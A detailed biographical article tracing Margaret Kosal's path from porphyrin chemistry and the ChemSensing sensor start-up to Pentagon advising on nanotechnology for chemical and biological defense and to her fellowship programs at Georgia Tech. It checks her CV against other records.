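# Margaret Kosal: her career from chemistry to international security

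## Chemistry training and the ChemSensing start-up, 1995–2003

Margaret E. Kosal is a scholar of international security who trained as a chemist. She is a professor and director of graduate studies at the Sam Nunn School of International Affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. Her Georgia Tech faculty profile, *Margaret E. Kosal*, describes two often overlapping interests, reducing the threat of weapons of mass destruction and understanding what new technologies mean for security. Before becoming an academic, she helped found a company that made chemical sensors, and she then advised the US Department of Defense.

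Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. Proliferation is the spread of weapons, or the knowledge and equipment to make them, to more states or groups. It is hard to stop partly because much of the equipment is dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful or military uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water but can also poison people. In Kosal's field, an emerging technology is one whose military and political effects are still uncertain, such as nanotechnology, gene editing or artificial intelligence.

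The fullest account of Kosal's career is her own curriculum vitae (Kosal 2024), dated 22 May 2024, before her promotion to full professor. Many of its entries can be checked against university profiles, published papers, a patent and government grant records. These sources mostly agree with it, and the discrepancies usually involve a date or a missing name.

### Two degrees and a disputed year

Kosal earned a bachelor's degree in chemistry, with honors, from the University of Southern California in 1995, by her own account. The Suslick Group, the laboratory where she did her doctorate, gives 1996 in its list of past members. Kosal is more likely to be right about her own graduation, though she can get dates wrong, as the next degree shows.

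Kosal earned her PhD in 2001 at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign under Kenneth Suslick, a chemistry professor. Her CV dates the degree to 2002, but *Taking the plunge*, an alumni profile (Peterson, 2007), gives 2001. The university's repository also gives 2001 as the year of issue for her dissertation, *Porphyrin Network Materials* (Kosal, 2001). She presented the work in her final doctoral seminar on 6 July of that year.

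Weapons were already on her mind, at least as a hobby. She told Peterson that in college she had been an "armchair arms-control wonk."

### Building a solid out of porphyrins

A porphyrin is a flat, ring-shaped molecule that can hold a metal atom at its centre. With a metal in place, it is called a metalloporphyrin; the haem in blood, for example, contains iron. Porphyrins are convenient molecular building blocks because they are roughly square and withstand heat better than most organic compounds.

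Kosal wanted to build a porous solid modeled on zeolites, minerals with pores so regular that they admit some molecules and shut out others. Zeolites dry liquids, separate chemicals and speed up reactions. A version with metalloporphyrins in its walls might do all this and also add oxygen to hydrocarbons, a reaction that metalloporphyrins catalyze well. Other chemists had already made porphyrin networks that looked porous in X-ray studies. But as Kosal complained in her seminar abstract, there was little evidence that these networks could take molecules in and let them out again, as working porous materials do.

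In *A functional zeolite analogue assembled from metalloporphyrins* (*Nature Materials*, 2002), Kosal, Chou and colleagues supplied that evidence for a compound they named PIZA-1 (for "porphyrinic Illinois zeolite analogue"). They heated cobalt chloride with a porphyrin that has an acid group at each of its four corners. Some of the cobalt lodged in the centres of the porphyrin rings. The rest formed rows of three ions, and each row bound acid groups from several neighbouring porphyrins. This pattern repeats in every direction to form a rigid framework with channels along three axes. The widest channels measure about 14 by 7 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the chambers where channels cross measure roughly 31 by 31 by 10 ångströms.

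The amount of empty space depended heavily on the shape of the cobalt joint. In PIZA-1 the three ions sit in a straight line, which forces the porphyrin rings to buckle and leaves 74% of the volume empty. Two related compounds, PIZA-2 and PIZA-3, have bent joints and nearly flat rings, and only 56% of their volume is empty. Not all of the empty space is usable. The team calculated that a probe the size of a water molecule could occupy 47.9% of PIZA-1's volume, compared with 27.2% for Zeolite 4A, a common drying agent.

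To test whether the holes could take in other molecules, the chemists first emptied them by heating the solid under vacuum for a day. They then soaked 10 milligrams of it in a test liquid, filtered and rinsed it, and heated it again while tracking its weight. From the weight lost, they calculated how many guest molecules had been inside. The framework survived this treatment. It lasted five days in vacuum above 250 °C and started to decompose only at about 375 °C.

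Water went in fastest and in the greatest quantity. One minute's exposure put 156 water molecules into each unit cell, the smallest repeating block of the crystal. Ten one-hour cycles on a single sample gave an average of 162, with a standard deviation of 9, so the material was not wearing out. That average corresponds to 78 millilitres of water per 100 grams of solid; the published figure for Zeolite 4A is 22. (Kosal and colleagues report still larger volumes for longer soaks, but two of these, 105 millilitres after a day and 162 after three weeks, are about a fifth too high for the molecule counts printed beside them. The advantage over the zeolite is large either way.)

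The framework also sorted molecules by size and shape. It took up 8.9 molecules of cyclohexylamine per unit cell but only 2.3 of dicyclohexylamine, which has two bulky rings instead of one. The three picolines have identical atoms and differ only in where a small side group sits, and uptake fell as that group came closer to the nitrogen atom that binds to cobalt. Hexane, which has no chemical group to attract it to the framework, hardly entered until the chemists washed the solid with mixtures of hexane and pyridine.

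In the last experiment, the closest to a practical use, Kosal and colleagues stirred 50 milligrams of PIZA-1 into water-saturated benzene, toluene and tetrahydrofuran, did the same with Zeolite 4A, and measured the water left behind. PIZA-1 dried the solvents better in an hour than the zeolite did in a day. They did not test PIZA-1 as a catalyst, although catalysis had been much of the reason for using porphyrins; that work was still in progress. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy paid for part of the research. By Kosal's account, *Chemical and Engineering News* picked the paper as a top result of 2002 in supramolecular chemistry, the study of how molecules assemble and bind selectively to one another.

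### Smelling with dyes

Metalloporphyrins are also useful because they change colour when something attaches to the metal. Blood from an artery, for example, is brighter than blood from a vein because oxygen has bound to the iron. Suslick and another of his doctoral students, Neal Rakow, used this colour change to make a sensor, which they described in *Nature* in August 2000. Kosal came to the technology through the laboratory and then the company, and did not co-write the paper.

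The device is a colorimetric sensor array, a grid of dyes whose combined colour changes identify a vapour or a dissolved chemical. *Seeing smells*, a 2007 review by Suslick, Bailey, Kosal and colleagues, calls it a digital extension of litmus paper. The researchers print spots of dye on a water-repellent membrane. Some dyes are metalloporphyrins, some respond to acidity, and some respond to the polarity of their surroundings. A scanner or digital camera records the grid before and after exposure to the vapour. Software subtracts each spot's original red, green and blue values from the new ones, and a computer compares the resulting difference map with a library of maps from known chemicals.

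Here is a toy case with only two dyes. All the colour values are invented.

| | Dye 1 red | Dye 1 green | Dye 1 blue | Dye 2 red | Dye 2 green | Dye 2 blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 200 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 140 | 60 |
| After exposure | 170 | 110 | 58 | 95 | 120 | 90 |
| Difference | −30 | +30 | −2 | +5 | −20 | +30 |
| Library pattern, vapour A | −28 | +33 | 0 | +4 | −22 | +27 |
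| Library pattern, vapour B | −5 | +10 | −2 | +25 | −20 | 0 |

Squaring the gap in each column, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a distance of about 5.6 between the unknown and vapour A. The same calculation gives about 48 for vapour B, so the unknown is much closer to A. No single dye had to be specific to A for this to work. The array in the 2007 review has 36 dyes, so it represents each smell as a list of 108 numbers.

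*Smelling in Color* (Potera, 2001) reported that the original array of ten metalloporphyrins gave distinct patterns within five minutes at concentrations from 2 parts per million down to 100 parts per billion. The human nose generally needs a few parts per million. *A Metalloporphyrin-Based Colorimetric Nose* (Rakow, 2001) reported responses at 35 parts per billion, but a wide range of chemicals could be told apart only at hundreds of parts per billion, and the second figure matters more for a detector. By 2007 the laboratory was reporting sensitivity in the low parts per billion for many amines, acids and sulphur compounds, all of which bind strongly to the dyes. Humidity, which interferes with many other electronic noses, had almost no effect.

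The array can identify a chemical only if its library already holds that chemical's pattern, and each concentration needs its own pattern. It produces a single pattern for a mixture and doesn't identify the components. A strong enough dose spoils the array, which is why Suslick and colleagues compare it to a fuse. Their most striking demonstration, sorting 100 compounds into sensible chemical families, used saturated vapours, which are far more concentrated than those a security officer would hope to detect. They also estimate from the range of colour values that the array could in principle recognise 10²² patterns, but nobody has tested this. In a trial with eighteen commercial beers, the array misidentified 3 of 94 samples. Nearly all these figures come from the inventors, and Suslick disclosed in the review that he was a director of ChemSensing with a significant financial interest in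 it.

### ChemSensing

Suslick and his students formed ChemSensing, Inc. to sell the array. Peterson names Suslick and Kosal as founders, along with "several other students". Kosal lists herself as co-founder and senior scientist from December 2000 to May 2003. Peterson says the company formed after her doctorate, but that is probably a little late, because Potera described it as setting up in Champaign, Illinois, in March 2001, when Kosal was still a student. The company then planned to sell a "smell camera" for about $1,000, possibly by that September. Two years later, ChemSensing was still describing a cheap portable monitor as a goal.

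Kosal is one of five inventors on US patent 7,261,857, Suslick, Rakow and colleagues (2007), *Colorimetric artificial nose having an array of dyes*. Her CV lists only four, leaving out William McNamara. The five applied in October 2002 and received the patent in August 2007, long after she had left. The patent builds on two earlier ones that do not name her. It adds the combination of a porphyrin or a similar compound with a dye that responds to acidity or polarity, both on the same support. It also covers an "artificial tongue" for liquids. The University of Illinois, not the company, owns the patent, and the National Institutes of Health and the Army helped fund the invention.

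Winning public funding was much of a senior scientist's job at a firm like this. Several of ChemSensing's awards came through the Small Business Innovation Research programme, under which federal agencies fund early research at small companies. Kosal lists five awards from her time there. A principal investigator (PI) is responsible for a funded project, and a co-PI shares that responsibility.

| Funder | Purpose | Amount | Dates Kosal gives | Her role |
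|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Detecting nitroaromatic explosives in real time | $99,000 | July 2002 – February 2003 | PI |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), small-business award | Detecting chemicals that terrorists might put in water-based liquids | $87,000 | January 2000 – June 2003 | PI |
| FDA, contract | Feasibility of an array for chemical agents in water and water–ethanol mixtures | $17,000 | November 2002 – March 2003 | PI |
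| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Monitoring trace toxic air pollutants | $69,750 | April – September 2003 | PI, with Avijit Sen as co-PI |
| State of Illinois | Gas sensor for medical, consumer and industrial use | $291,125 | September 2002 – August 2005 | Co-PI, 30% share |

Kosal dates the start of the $87,000 FDA award to January 2000, which can't be right if the award went to ChemSensing. That is eleven months before she says she co-founded the company and seven months before the sensor appeared in *Nature*. She may have meant January 2003, though this is a guess. That date would make it a six-month project, about as long as the firm's other small-business awards.

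Credit for the EPA award is unclear. Kosal claims half, but *Colorimetric Monitoring of Trace Toxic Air Pollutants*, the EPA's public record of the project, names Sen as the investigator and does not mention her. The two may have shared the work under his name, or he may have taken it over, because she left in the second month. ChemSensing proposed to test fifteen hazardous compounds and hoped eventually to detect them at parts per trillion, concentrations about a thousand times lower than the best results in the 2007 review.

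The five awards total $563,875. Suslick's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) puts the company's total funding between 2001 and 2007 at $12 million, so Kosal's projects brought in less than 5% of it. Three of the four federal awards were for detecting explosives or chemical agents, and in July 2002 she gave a talk on using the array to detect chemical and biological warfare agents. The company was also considering other markets. The Illinois award, the largest of the five, was for medical, consumer and industrial sensors, and a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a ChemSensing proposal to monitor kidney dialysis.

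### Why she left

According to Peterson, Kosal had wanted to use the technology to find landmines and chemical and biological agents, and when ChemSensing narrowed its focus to detecting upper respiratory infections, she decided that she cared more about security. This is her own account, given to an alumni magazine four years later, but it is consistent with the grants. She left in May 2003, spent the summer as a visiting scientist in the university's School of Chemical Sciences, and then took a fellowship in nonproliferation policy in California.

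ChemSensing's medical work succeeded commercially under a successor company. Suslick says ChemSensing operated from 2001 to 2007 and describes iSense Systems, which he co-founded in 2008, as its successor for biomedical uses. The French diagnostics firm bioMérieux bought an iSense subsidiary, Specific Diagnostics, for $420 million in July 2022. Oddly, Iridescent Sensors, which Suslick also runs, gives $430 million and 2023 in *Our Story*. Kosal lists no role in any of these later firms.

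Suslick founded Iridescent Sensors in 2022 to pursue the array's uses outside medicine. The company is now using NSF money to develop a handheld version that would warn police and firefighters of toxic gases, which is close to what Kosal had wanted from the technology twenty years earlier.

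## Policy fellowships and advising the Pentagon, 2003–2013

Kosal began writing and speaking about security policy before she left ChemSensing. In January 2003 she co-wrote an article for *The Public I* on poorly secured nuclear material, and in June she wrote another on US weapons policy and two treaty conferences. That summer, according to her CV, she spoke in Moscow about US biodefense programs and the growing number of maximum-containment laboratories.

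### Monterey and Stanford

Her first full-time policy job, from August 2003 to August 2004, was a postdoctoral fellowship at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California. Her first article for the center, a primer on chemical and biological weapons detectors, drew on what she already knew. She then wrote a case study with D. A. Anderson on the risk of terrorists tampering with animal feed. The *Journal of Animal Science* published it in 2004, and she briefed the CIA on the subject the following March. While at Monterey, she also taught at the Naval Postgraduate School and joined an FBI working group on chemical terrorism.

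In 2004 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, awarded Kosal $283,589 to study how police and emergency crews should use chemical and biological detectors. The project would have run from September 2004 to December 2005, but she turned it down to take a fellowship at Stanford. The award was larger than the four ChemSensing awards she had led combined ($272,750). She still lists it among her grants, marked as declined, so it does not count toward the money she has raised.

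She spent a year from September 2004 as a science fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The program put scientists alongside historians and social scientists. Peterson says she studied homeland security exercises, weapons sensors and the improvised bombs that insurgents were using in Iraq. In April 2005 she was an observer and controller at one such exercise, a national rehearsal for chemical, biological and vehicle-bomb attacks.

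That year, Kosal mainly argued that the United States had its priorities wrong. At a conference in early 2005, which Levy reported on in *Fighting terror*, she said that federal plans concentrated on a biological attack big enough to infect tens of thousands of people. "We may be missing a lower-tech threat of much higher probability," she said, meaning improvised chemical weapons. Insurgents already knew how to build bombs, and adding a commercial chemical was much easier than engineering a pathogen. Levy cites a count of 265 terrorist attacks between 1910 and 2003 that involved unconventional weapons. Of these, 76% were chemical, 17% biological, 7% radiological and none nuclear.

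Those percentages are shares of attacks, not deaths. Steven Block, a Stanford biophysicist at the same conference, agreed that chemicals had killed more people so far, but he thought an untreatable infection could kill far more in the future. Kosal was talking about the most likely kind of attack, while Block was concerned with how deadly one could be.

Peterson credits Kosal with foreseeing the chlorine bombs that appeared in Iraq at the end of 2006. The claim holds up because Levy had published her warning well before the attacks. *Homeland Security Authorities Fear Chemical Terrorism in U.S.*, in *World Politics Review*, confirms that insurgents set off truck bombs containing industrial chlorine. Kosal had expected chemicals to add little to military casualties from roadside bombs, and more to casualties in enclosed spaces.

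Kosal said that commercial chemicals might be too common for controls to be worth the effort, so the best policy might be to reduce terrorists' motivation. She conceded that this might not be feasible soon.

### Who attacks chemical plants?

Motivation was also the subject of her best-known paper from this period. Kosal (2006), in *Terrorism Targeting Industrial Chemical Facilities*, collected incidents in which non-state groups had targeted the chemical industry and asked why they had chosen it. The journal *Studies in Conflict & Terrorism* published the paper in October 2006. (The Justice Department's online library gives January 2007, with a different volume and page numbers, but Kosal's CV agrees with the journal's record.)

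Attackers' motives matter when a government decides which plants to guard. If it ranks plants only by how much toxic gas they could release, it will put its guards around the biggest tanks. Some of those guards will be in the wrong place if attackers pick plants because they hate the company. In most of the cases Kosal found, the target was the company rather than the chemicals on the site. Domestic politics seemed to be the usual motive, but Kosal acknowledged that the small number of attacks made it hard to find patterns.

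According to Peterson's profile, Kosal looked at every domestic terrorist attack on a chemical facility since the early 1960s and found that all of them came from outside the plant. She told him this contradicted the main policy directive, which focused on sabotage by employees. The abstract of her paper is more modest, describing the analysis as "challenging the 'insider' threat paradigm." Both accounts question the focus on insiders, but the claim that every attack came from outside is from Peterson's profile.

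Kosal's cases are good evidence that policy was neglecting outsiders, but weaker evidence that it could safely neglect insiders, even if outsiders carried out every attack. If insiders were behind one attack in ten, a set of 20 attacks (an invented number) would still include no insiders about 12% of the time. Past attacks are also an imperfect guide, because people who wanted to hurt a company could do so from the fence, whereas someone who wanted to release the chemicals might find an employee much more useful.

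Peterson adds that the study "had an impact on how chemical plants take defensive measures." He gives no example, and there is none in the history of federal regulation. Many chemical facilities had no federal security rules when the Congressional Research Service (2005) surveyed the subject. The Department of Homeland Security issued its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in April 2007, six months after Kosal's paper, so the timing allows for the possibility that the paper influenced them. However, Rooijakkers and Sadiq, in *Critical Infrastructure, Terrorism, and the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*, attribute the rules to Congress, which was responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to growing concern about the industry.

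The rules did not drop the insider threat either. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), from a committee Kosal vice-chaired, found that they included some practical but seemingly limited measures against insiders. The committee also found that the federal strategy documents it surveyed never explicitly mentioned insiders in connection with chemical terrorism. Kosal thought in 2006 that policy focused too much on insiders, and her committee later thought it focused too little on them, but both could be right because the policies had changed. Some companies may have moved their guards after reading her paper, but there is no visible evidence that it changed plant defenses.

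Kosal also contributed, as one of twelve authors, to a much longer study, *Assessing Terrorist Motivations for Attacking Critical Infrastructure* (Ackerman, Abhayaratne and colleagues, 2007). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory issued it in January 2007, but the work is probably older, because the Monterey center completed a study with the same title in August 2004, her last month there.

### Inside the Office of the Secretary of Defense

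Kosal was a science and technology adviser at the Pentagon from September 2005 to August 2007. She worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian staff that helps the defense secretary set policy and oversee the department. Her CV places her under the "Assistant Secretary for Nuclear, Chemical, and Biological Defense," which appears to be a later title. The Department of Defense's *DoD CBDP Annual Report to Congress* (2008), published nine months after she left, still uses the older title, Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Nuclear and Chemical and Biological Defense Programs.

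Kosal's Pentagon job was very probably a fellowship placement through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which runs a program that sends scientists to work in the federal government. She held an AAAS science and technology policy fellowship from 2005 to 2007, the same years as the Pentagon job, and Georgia Tech calls her an AAAS "Defense Policy Fellow." But Kosal lists the fellowship under honors and the job under employment, without connecting them.

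She worked on emerging technology, especially nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of molecules. She had to consider both its defensive uses and how an enemy might use it. Peterson's examples of defensive uses are sensors for chemical and biological weapons, vaccines that need no refrigeration, and better protective clothing for soldiers.

Much of the work was coordination, as the list of her duties shows:

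| Body | What it was for | Kosal's part |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control Technology Working Group | Coordinating arms-control technology across agencies; it reported to the National Security Council | Executive secretary, 2005–2007 |
| National Nanotechnology Initiative | Coordinating federal nanotechnology research | Represented the Pentagon's chemical and biological defense program on a subcommittee, 2005–2007 |
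| Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) | The Pentagon agency for countering WMD | First liaison to its chemical and biological defense directorate |
| NATO Nanotechnology for Defense Working Group | Cooperation among allies | Led US involvement |

The first two rows come from Kosal's own list and the last two from Georgia Tech, which gives no dates for them. She also sat on a Defense Intelligence Agency team on WMD, and in April 2007 she briefed an expert group under the Director of National Intelligence on the threat from nanotechnology combined with biology. OSD gave her its Award for Excellence that year. Her committee memberships are easier to establish than the advice she gave or how the committees acted on it.

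DTRA had a nanotechnology program of its own. Christine Peterson, who worked for Foresight, a nanotechnology organization, describes the program's official plan in *Nanotechnology for chemical and biological defense*. (She is not the Peterson who wrote the alumni profile.) The program had $5 million to spend between mid-2005 and the autumn of 2007. DTRA planned to identify promising materials for a larger effort in 2008, add money to existing projects on detection, protection and decontamination, and test products already on sale. Where these left gaps, it would pay for basic research. Kosal's next project dealt with a much more distant future than this small, short-term program.

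### Four versions of 2030

In January 2007 Kosal chaired a three-day workshop on nanotechnology for chemical and biological defense, attended by 110 scientists, social scientists and military experts. The Department of Defense paid for it. It was probably held in New Mexico, since Christine Peterson wrote a post at Albuquerque airport on her way home from a three-day workshop on the same subject.

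Nobody at the workshop could know what nanotechnology would be able to do in 2030, so the organizers used four scenarios instead of a single forecast. Koblenz (2010), in *Nanotechnology for Chemical and Biological Defense*, a review of the book that followed, explains that the scenarios differed in the speed of technological progress and the kind of adversary that most threatened the United States. Two options for each would give four scenarios. For instance, one might combine fast progress with a state as the main enemy, and another slow progress with a terrorist group.

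The participants could then work backwards from these futures. They asked what defenses the country would want in each one, what materials or devices those defenses would require, and what research would have to come first. The method is attractive because research that helps in all four futures is a safer choice than research that helps only if a particular forecast comes true. However, the results depend on who imagines the futures.

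Another review, Šercer's *Nanotechnology for Chemical and Biological Defense* (2010), describes one of the visions for 2030, a proposed detector that would imitate the immune system. The body can distinguish its own cells from foreign microbes, including many it has never encountered. A detector with the same ability could, in principle, detect an unfamiliar agent without a library like the ChemSensing array's. Researchers would have to combine molecular biology, biochemistry, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence to build one. They would also need to know how a nanomaterial's structure determines its behavior, which Kosal treats as the foundation for all the 2030 countermeasures.

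She eventually listed eight research priorities, including the link between structure and function, materials that could assemble themselves cheaply in large quantities, and materials that could tolerate damage. She also called for more international cooperation on research.

Other groups at the workshop considered misuse. According to Christine Peterson's later post, *Nanotechnology for chemical and biological defense: the book*, they discussed new or improved chemical and biological agents, the harmful effects of nanomaterials on health, and ways around vaccines and other medical protection. They left out self-replicating machines, a common fear in popular writing on nanotechnology, as too remote for the period. "I found the workshop scary," Peterson wrote. But Kosal judged the threat at the time to be low because the technology was still so limited. She argued for making policy then, before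 hostile uses began to look inevitable.

### From workshop to book

Kosal presented the results to a defense electronics symposium in June 2007, shortly before she left the Pentagon for Georgia Tech. She wrote up the exercise in *Scenarios for Anticipating Emerging Technology* (Kosal, 2008), a chapter in a yearbook on nanotechnology and society. In December 2008 she and K. J. Dennison completed a 67-page report for DTRA on basic research for chemical and biological defense. Springer published her book, *Nanotechnology for Chemical and Biological Defense*, in 2009.

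Kosal wrote the book alone, combining the workshop's findings with her own research, although Christine Peterson calls it a proceedings volume and Kosal its editor. The book is more a product of Kosal's Pentagon years than its date suggests. In her CV, she marks work she did at Georgia Tech with an asterisk, and this book doesn't have one.

The longest chapter in ambition, if not in pages, forecasts what nanotechnology would do for protection, detection, decontamination and medical treatment by 2010, 2020 and 2030. Koblenz, who directed the biodefense program at George Mason University, considers it the heart of the book. He found the explanations clear and the research agenda convincing, and he was glad that Kosal had kept her head about the threat in a field prone to doomsday stories. He also had several complaints:

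- Kosal wrote about soldiers and neglected civilians. Hospitals, fire departments and public health agencies have different laws, budgets and sponsors.
- She was too optimistic, especially about the near term. Most of her predictions had sound science behind them, but much of it was still basic laboratory research. (Her comparison of future protective suits to a shield from *Star Trek* did not help.)
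- Her proposals for encouraging innovation were neither strong nor original.
- She did not ask whether defensive research might itself produce knowledge useful for weapons, or how Russia and China would see the Pentagon's heavy spending on nanotechnology.

The last complaint is the most serious because dual-use technology was Kosal's specialty. It may be slightly unfair, since the book warns, according to Šercer's summary, that adversaries could exploit unwanted results from biomedical and nanomaterial experiments. But that warning is about research in general. Koblenz wanted her to apply it to the program she was recommending, and a book written to guide Pentagon research was the obvious place to do so.

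Two other reviews were kinder but less probing, and consist mostly of summary. Lele (2010), an Indian air force officer at a defense institute in New Delhi, liked how the scenarios in *Nanotechnology for Chemical and Biological Defense* structured the technical material, and put the book "in a must read category." Šercer recommended it to anyone responsible for national defense or working with nano- or biotechnology.

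### A year with the Army

Kosal kept advising the government after she became an academic. She was a technical adviser on nanotechnology to the Defense Intelligence Agency analysts who studied China's forces until 2009, and an associate of the National Intelligence Council from 2008 to 2011. In July 2012 she took a year's leave from Georgia Tech and returned to Washington full-time.

In her new post, she was a senior adviser in the Strategic Studies Group of the Army's chief of staff, the service's most senior officer. Her grade was GS-15, the top of the federal government's main civilian pay scale. The Modern War Institute at West Point confirms that she was in the group's first cohort.

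In June 2013 Kosal and four colleagues, Cheatham, Degen, Pauls and Reese, finished a 153-page report, *Testing Assumptions about the Role of Land Power in 2030*. Like her workshop, the report was about 2030, but its subject was what the United States would need an army for. Kosal says she was lead author of about a quarter of it. Her parts covered emerging technology and strategy for countering WMD.

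She also led the writing of a recommendation headed "Own the Counter-WMD Mission." The heading suggests that the Army should take charge of a task it shared with other parts of the military. An Army study group might be expected to recommend a larger role for the Army, but Kosal had worked on the problem for a decade before she joined the group. Her leave ended in July, and in August she gave a seminar at the Nunn School on strategy, technology and the future of US ground forces.

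## Georgia Tech posts, fellowship programs and national committees

By the time of that seminar, Kosal had been at Georgia Tech for six years. She came straight from the Pentagon in August 2007 as a visiting assistant professor, became a regular assistant professor a year later, and was promoted to associate professor in August 2015. *Margaret Kosal*, a biography from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), dates her full professorship to August 2025. Georgia Tech was still processing her appointment as director of graduate studies in May 2024 and was using the title by March 2025.

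The Nunn School, named after the former US senator Sam Nunn, teaches international affairs at a university better known for engineering. Kosal's first course there, on emerging technologies and security, had four students. Her introductory course on science, technology and international affairs had 111 students in fall 2013, and a new course on WMD had 101 in spring 2016. She has also taught intelligence, US defense policy, terrorism and counterinsurgency, and, according to her own list, has supervised more than fifty undergraduates in independent research. She and two of those students presented a paper on WMD in the video game *Call of Duty* at an academic conference in 2011.

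Georgia Tech gave her an award for mentoring undergraduate researchers in 2014 and one for teaching in 2015. In March 2025, the AAAS named her a fellow, her most prominent honor. According to Georgia Tech's *Two Ivan Allen College Faculty Named AAAS Fellows*, the association cited her help in developing "testable frameworks" for studying how science, technology and security affect one another. That announcement lists her in the 2025 class, while the campus-wide one lists her in the 2024 class. The 2024 date is probably right, since the AAAS usually announces a class early in the following year. The honor is separate from the AAAS policy fellowship she held while at the Pentagon.

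### The Sam Nunn Security Program

The fellowship program that Kosal later directed predates her arrival at Georgia Tech. In January 2003, while she was still at ChemSensing, Georgia Tech (2003) announced a three-year, $1.3 million grant from the MacArthur Foundation to teach security policy to scientists and engineers. Fellows would attend weekly seminars and a two-week summer workshop, go on field trips, and do research. The university planned to recruit them nationally, from doctoral students to people in mid-career, and to include social scientists among the teachers. MacArthur funded nine other universities at the same time, including Illinois, where Kosal had trained, and Stanford, where she would soon hold a similar fellowship.

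Georgia Tech's *Sam Nunn School Receives MacArthur Foundation Grant* reports that the foundation renewed its grant in January 2006, giving $1.84 million over five years. The money supported dozens of fellowships and paid for a new tenured post in science, technology and international security. Kosal's background fits the post, and she arrived nineteen months later, but in a visiting position, and it is unclear whether she ever filled the tenured one.

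Kosal became the program's associate director in September 2013, soon after her year with the Army, and its director in July 2015. Each class worked for a year on a shared theme. From 2017 to 2020, the year ended with a briefing to US Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the military's special operations forces, at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida. (The 2020 briefing was by video.)

The class of 2017–18 studied the proliferation of weapons technology. Its ten fellows came from fields including aerospace engineering, economics, biology and history (Pearson, 2018, *Sam Nunn Security Program Fellows Brief Special Operations Command Senior Leadership*). Their mentors included staff from Special Operations Command's own university and two Nunn School professors, the retired Air Force general Phil Breedlove and the retired admiral James Winnefeld. On 2 May 2018 the fellows briefed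 the command's senior leaders on faked video and its effects on political stability, the limits of GPS, attacks on agriculture, neurotechnology, climate change and the misuse of equipment designed for humanitarian work. They also gave the command a written report.

The program had changed since 2003. Georgia Tech's *2018-19 Sam Nunn Security Fellows and Director* lists ten fellows, all already at Georgia Tech or its applied research arm. Nine were graduate students, including three in international affairs and one in public policy, so a program designed to bring scientists into security policy was now also teaching people already in the field. It still included fellows from outside it, such as an electrical engineer who studied the atmosphere of Venus using microwaves and wanted to learn how governments use reconnaissance satellites.

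The audience had also narrowed. MacArthur had wanted more independent experts who could give objective technical advice. Fellows who spend a year preparing a briefing for one military command, with help from its staff, get an unusually attentive audience, but they may be less inclined to question the command's goals. A written report to the command doesn't show whether the command used their advice.

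Kosal directed the program until December 2021. She names no successor, and the last briefing she lists is from April 2020. It is unclear whether the program still runs.

### From class project to book

The fellows' research also went into books that Kosal edited. Pearson links the first one to the class of 2015–16. The other pairings in this table are based on the close match between the books' titles and the briefings' themes.

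| Likely class | Book | Publisher and date | Chapters with a student or fellow as author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | *Technology and the Intelligence Community* | Springer, April 2018 | 14 |
| 2016–17 | *Disruptive and Game Changing Technologies in Modern Warfare* | Springer, October 2019 | 8 |
| 2017–18 | *Proliferation of Weapons- and Dual-Use Technologies* | Springer, August 2021 | 10 |
| 2018–19 | *Emerging Technologies and Future of Conflict Deterrence* | Submitted to Springer, December 2023 | 12 |
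| Unclear | *Innovate for Future Threats* | Submitted to Routledge, March 2024 | 11 |

The chapter counts come from Kosal, and for the three published books they include chapters that students co-wrote. In the 2021 book, for example, M. Tennenbaum and Kosal wrote a 52-page chapter on how people might misuse cheap scientific equipment meant for disaster relief and development. The class of 2017–18 had briefed the command on much the same subject. According to Kosal, NATO recognized the 2019 volume as one of its top books of 2021.

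A published chapter on security policy is a useful credential for a doctoral student in chemistry or aerospace engineering, but the books have been slow to appear. The first came out about two years after its class finished, and the third took more than three years. If the deterrence volume came from the class of 2018–19, its manuscript reached the publisher four and a half years after the briefing, which is a long time for a subject that changes as quickly as faked video.

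Both manuscripts were still under review in May 2024. Neither appears in the Georgia Tech profile's book list, which ends in 2021. Their absence is weak evidence that they remain unpublished, because the profile also omits journal articles that Kosal published after 2022.

### Officers on campus

Kosal also founded the Nunn School's Military Fellows Program, which brings officers to campus for a year to do research, speak to classes and get to know students, many of whom have never talked with a member of the armed forces. According to Georgia Tech's *Sam Nunn School of International Affairs Again Selected to Host US Navy* (2020), she launched the program in 2014 with two Army fellows, and nine officers had come by July 2020. The total matches her own list of fellows, but the first two officers on that list came in 2015–16. She may have set up the program in 2014 and received her first fellows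 a year later.

The Air Force and Navy later joined the Army in sending officers, and by May 2024 Kosal had listed twenty. Many worked on subjects not closely related to hers, such as Army logistics, Taiwan and the new Space Force. Colonel Lonnie Carlson, one of the first, worked closer to her field. In January 2017 the command's university published a monograph he wrote with Kosal on using special operations forces to prevent the spread of WMD.

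The officers also mentored students on an undergraduate research team that Kosal led from 2016 to 2018, and the students presented their final briefings to the officers.

### Savannah River and a journal

In June 2022 Kosal became the first person to hold a joint appointment at Georgia Tech and Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL), a Department of Energy laboratory in Aiken, South Carolina. SRNL made her the first senior fellow of its new Nonproliferation Applied Science Center (SRNL, 2022). Her job was to help decide what the center should do. One of the center's aims was to update nonproliferation work for a growing market in nuclear reactors and fuel.

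Kosal had already served on the Georgia Tech team that contributed to the successful bid by Battelle, a research contractor, to manage the laboratory, and had been the university's liaison there since the spring of 2021. Georgia Tech's head of research sat on the board of the company that ran the laboratory.

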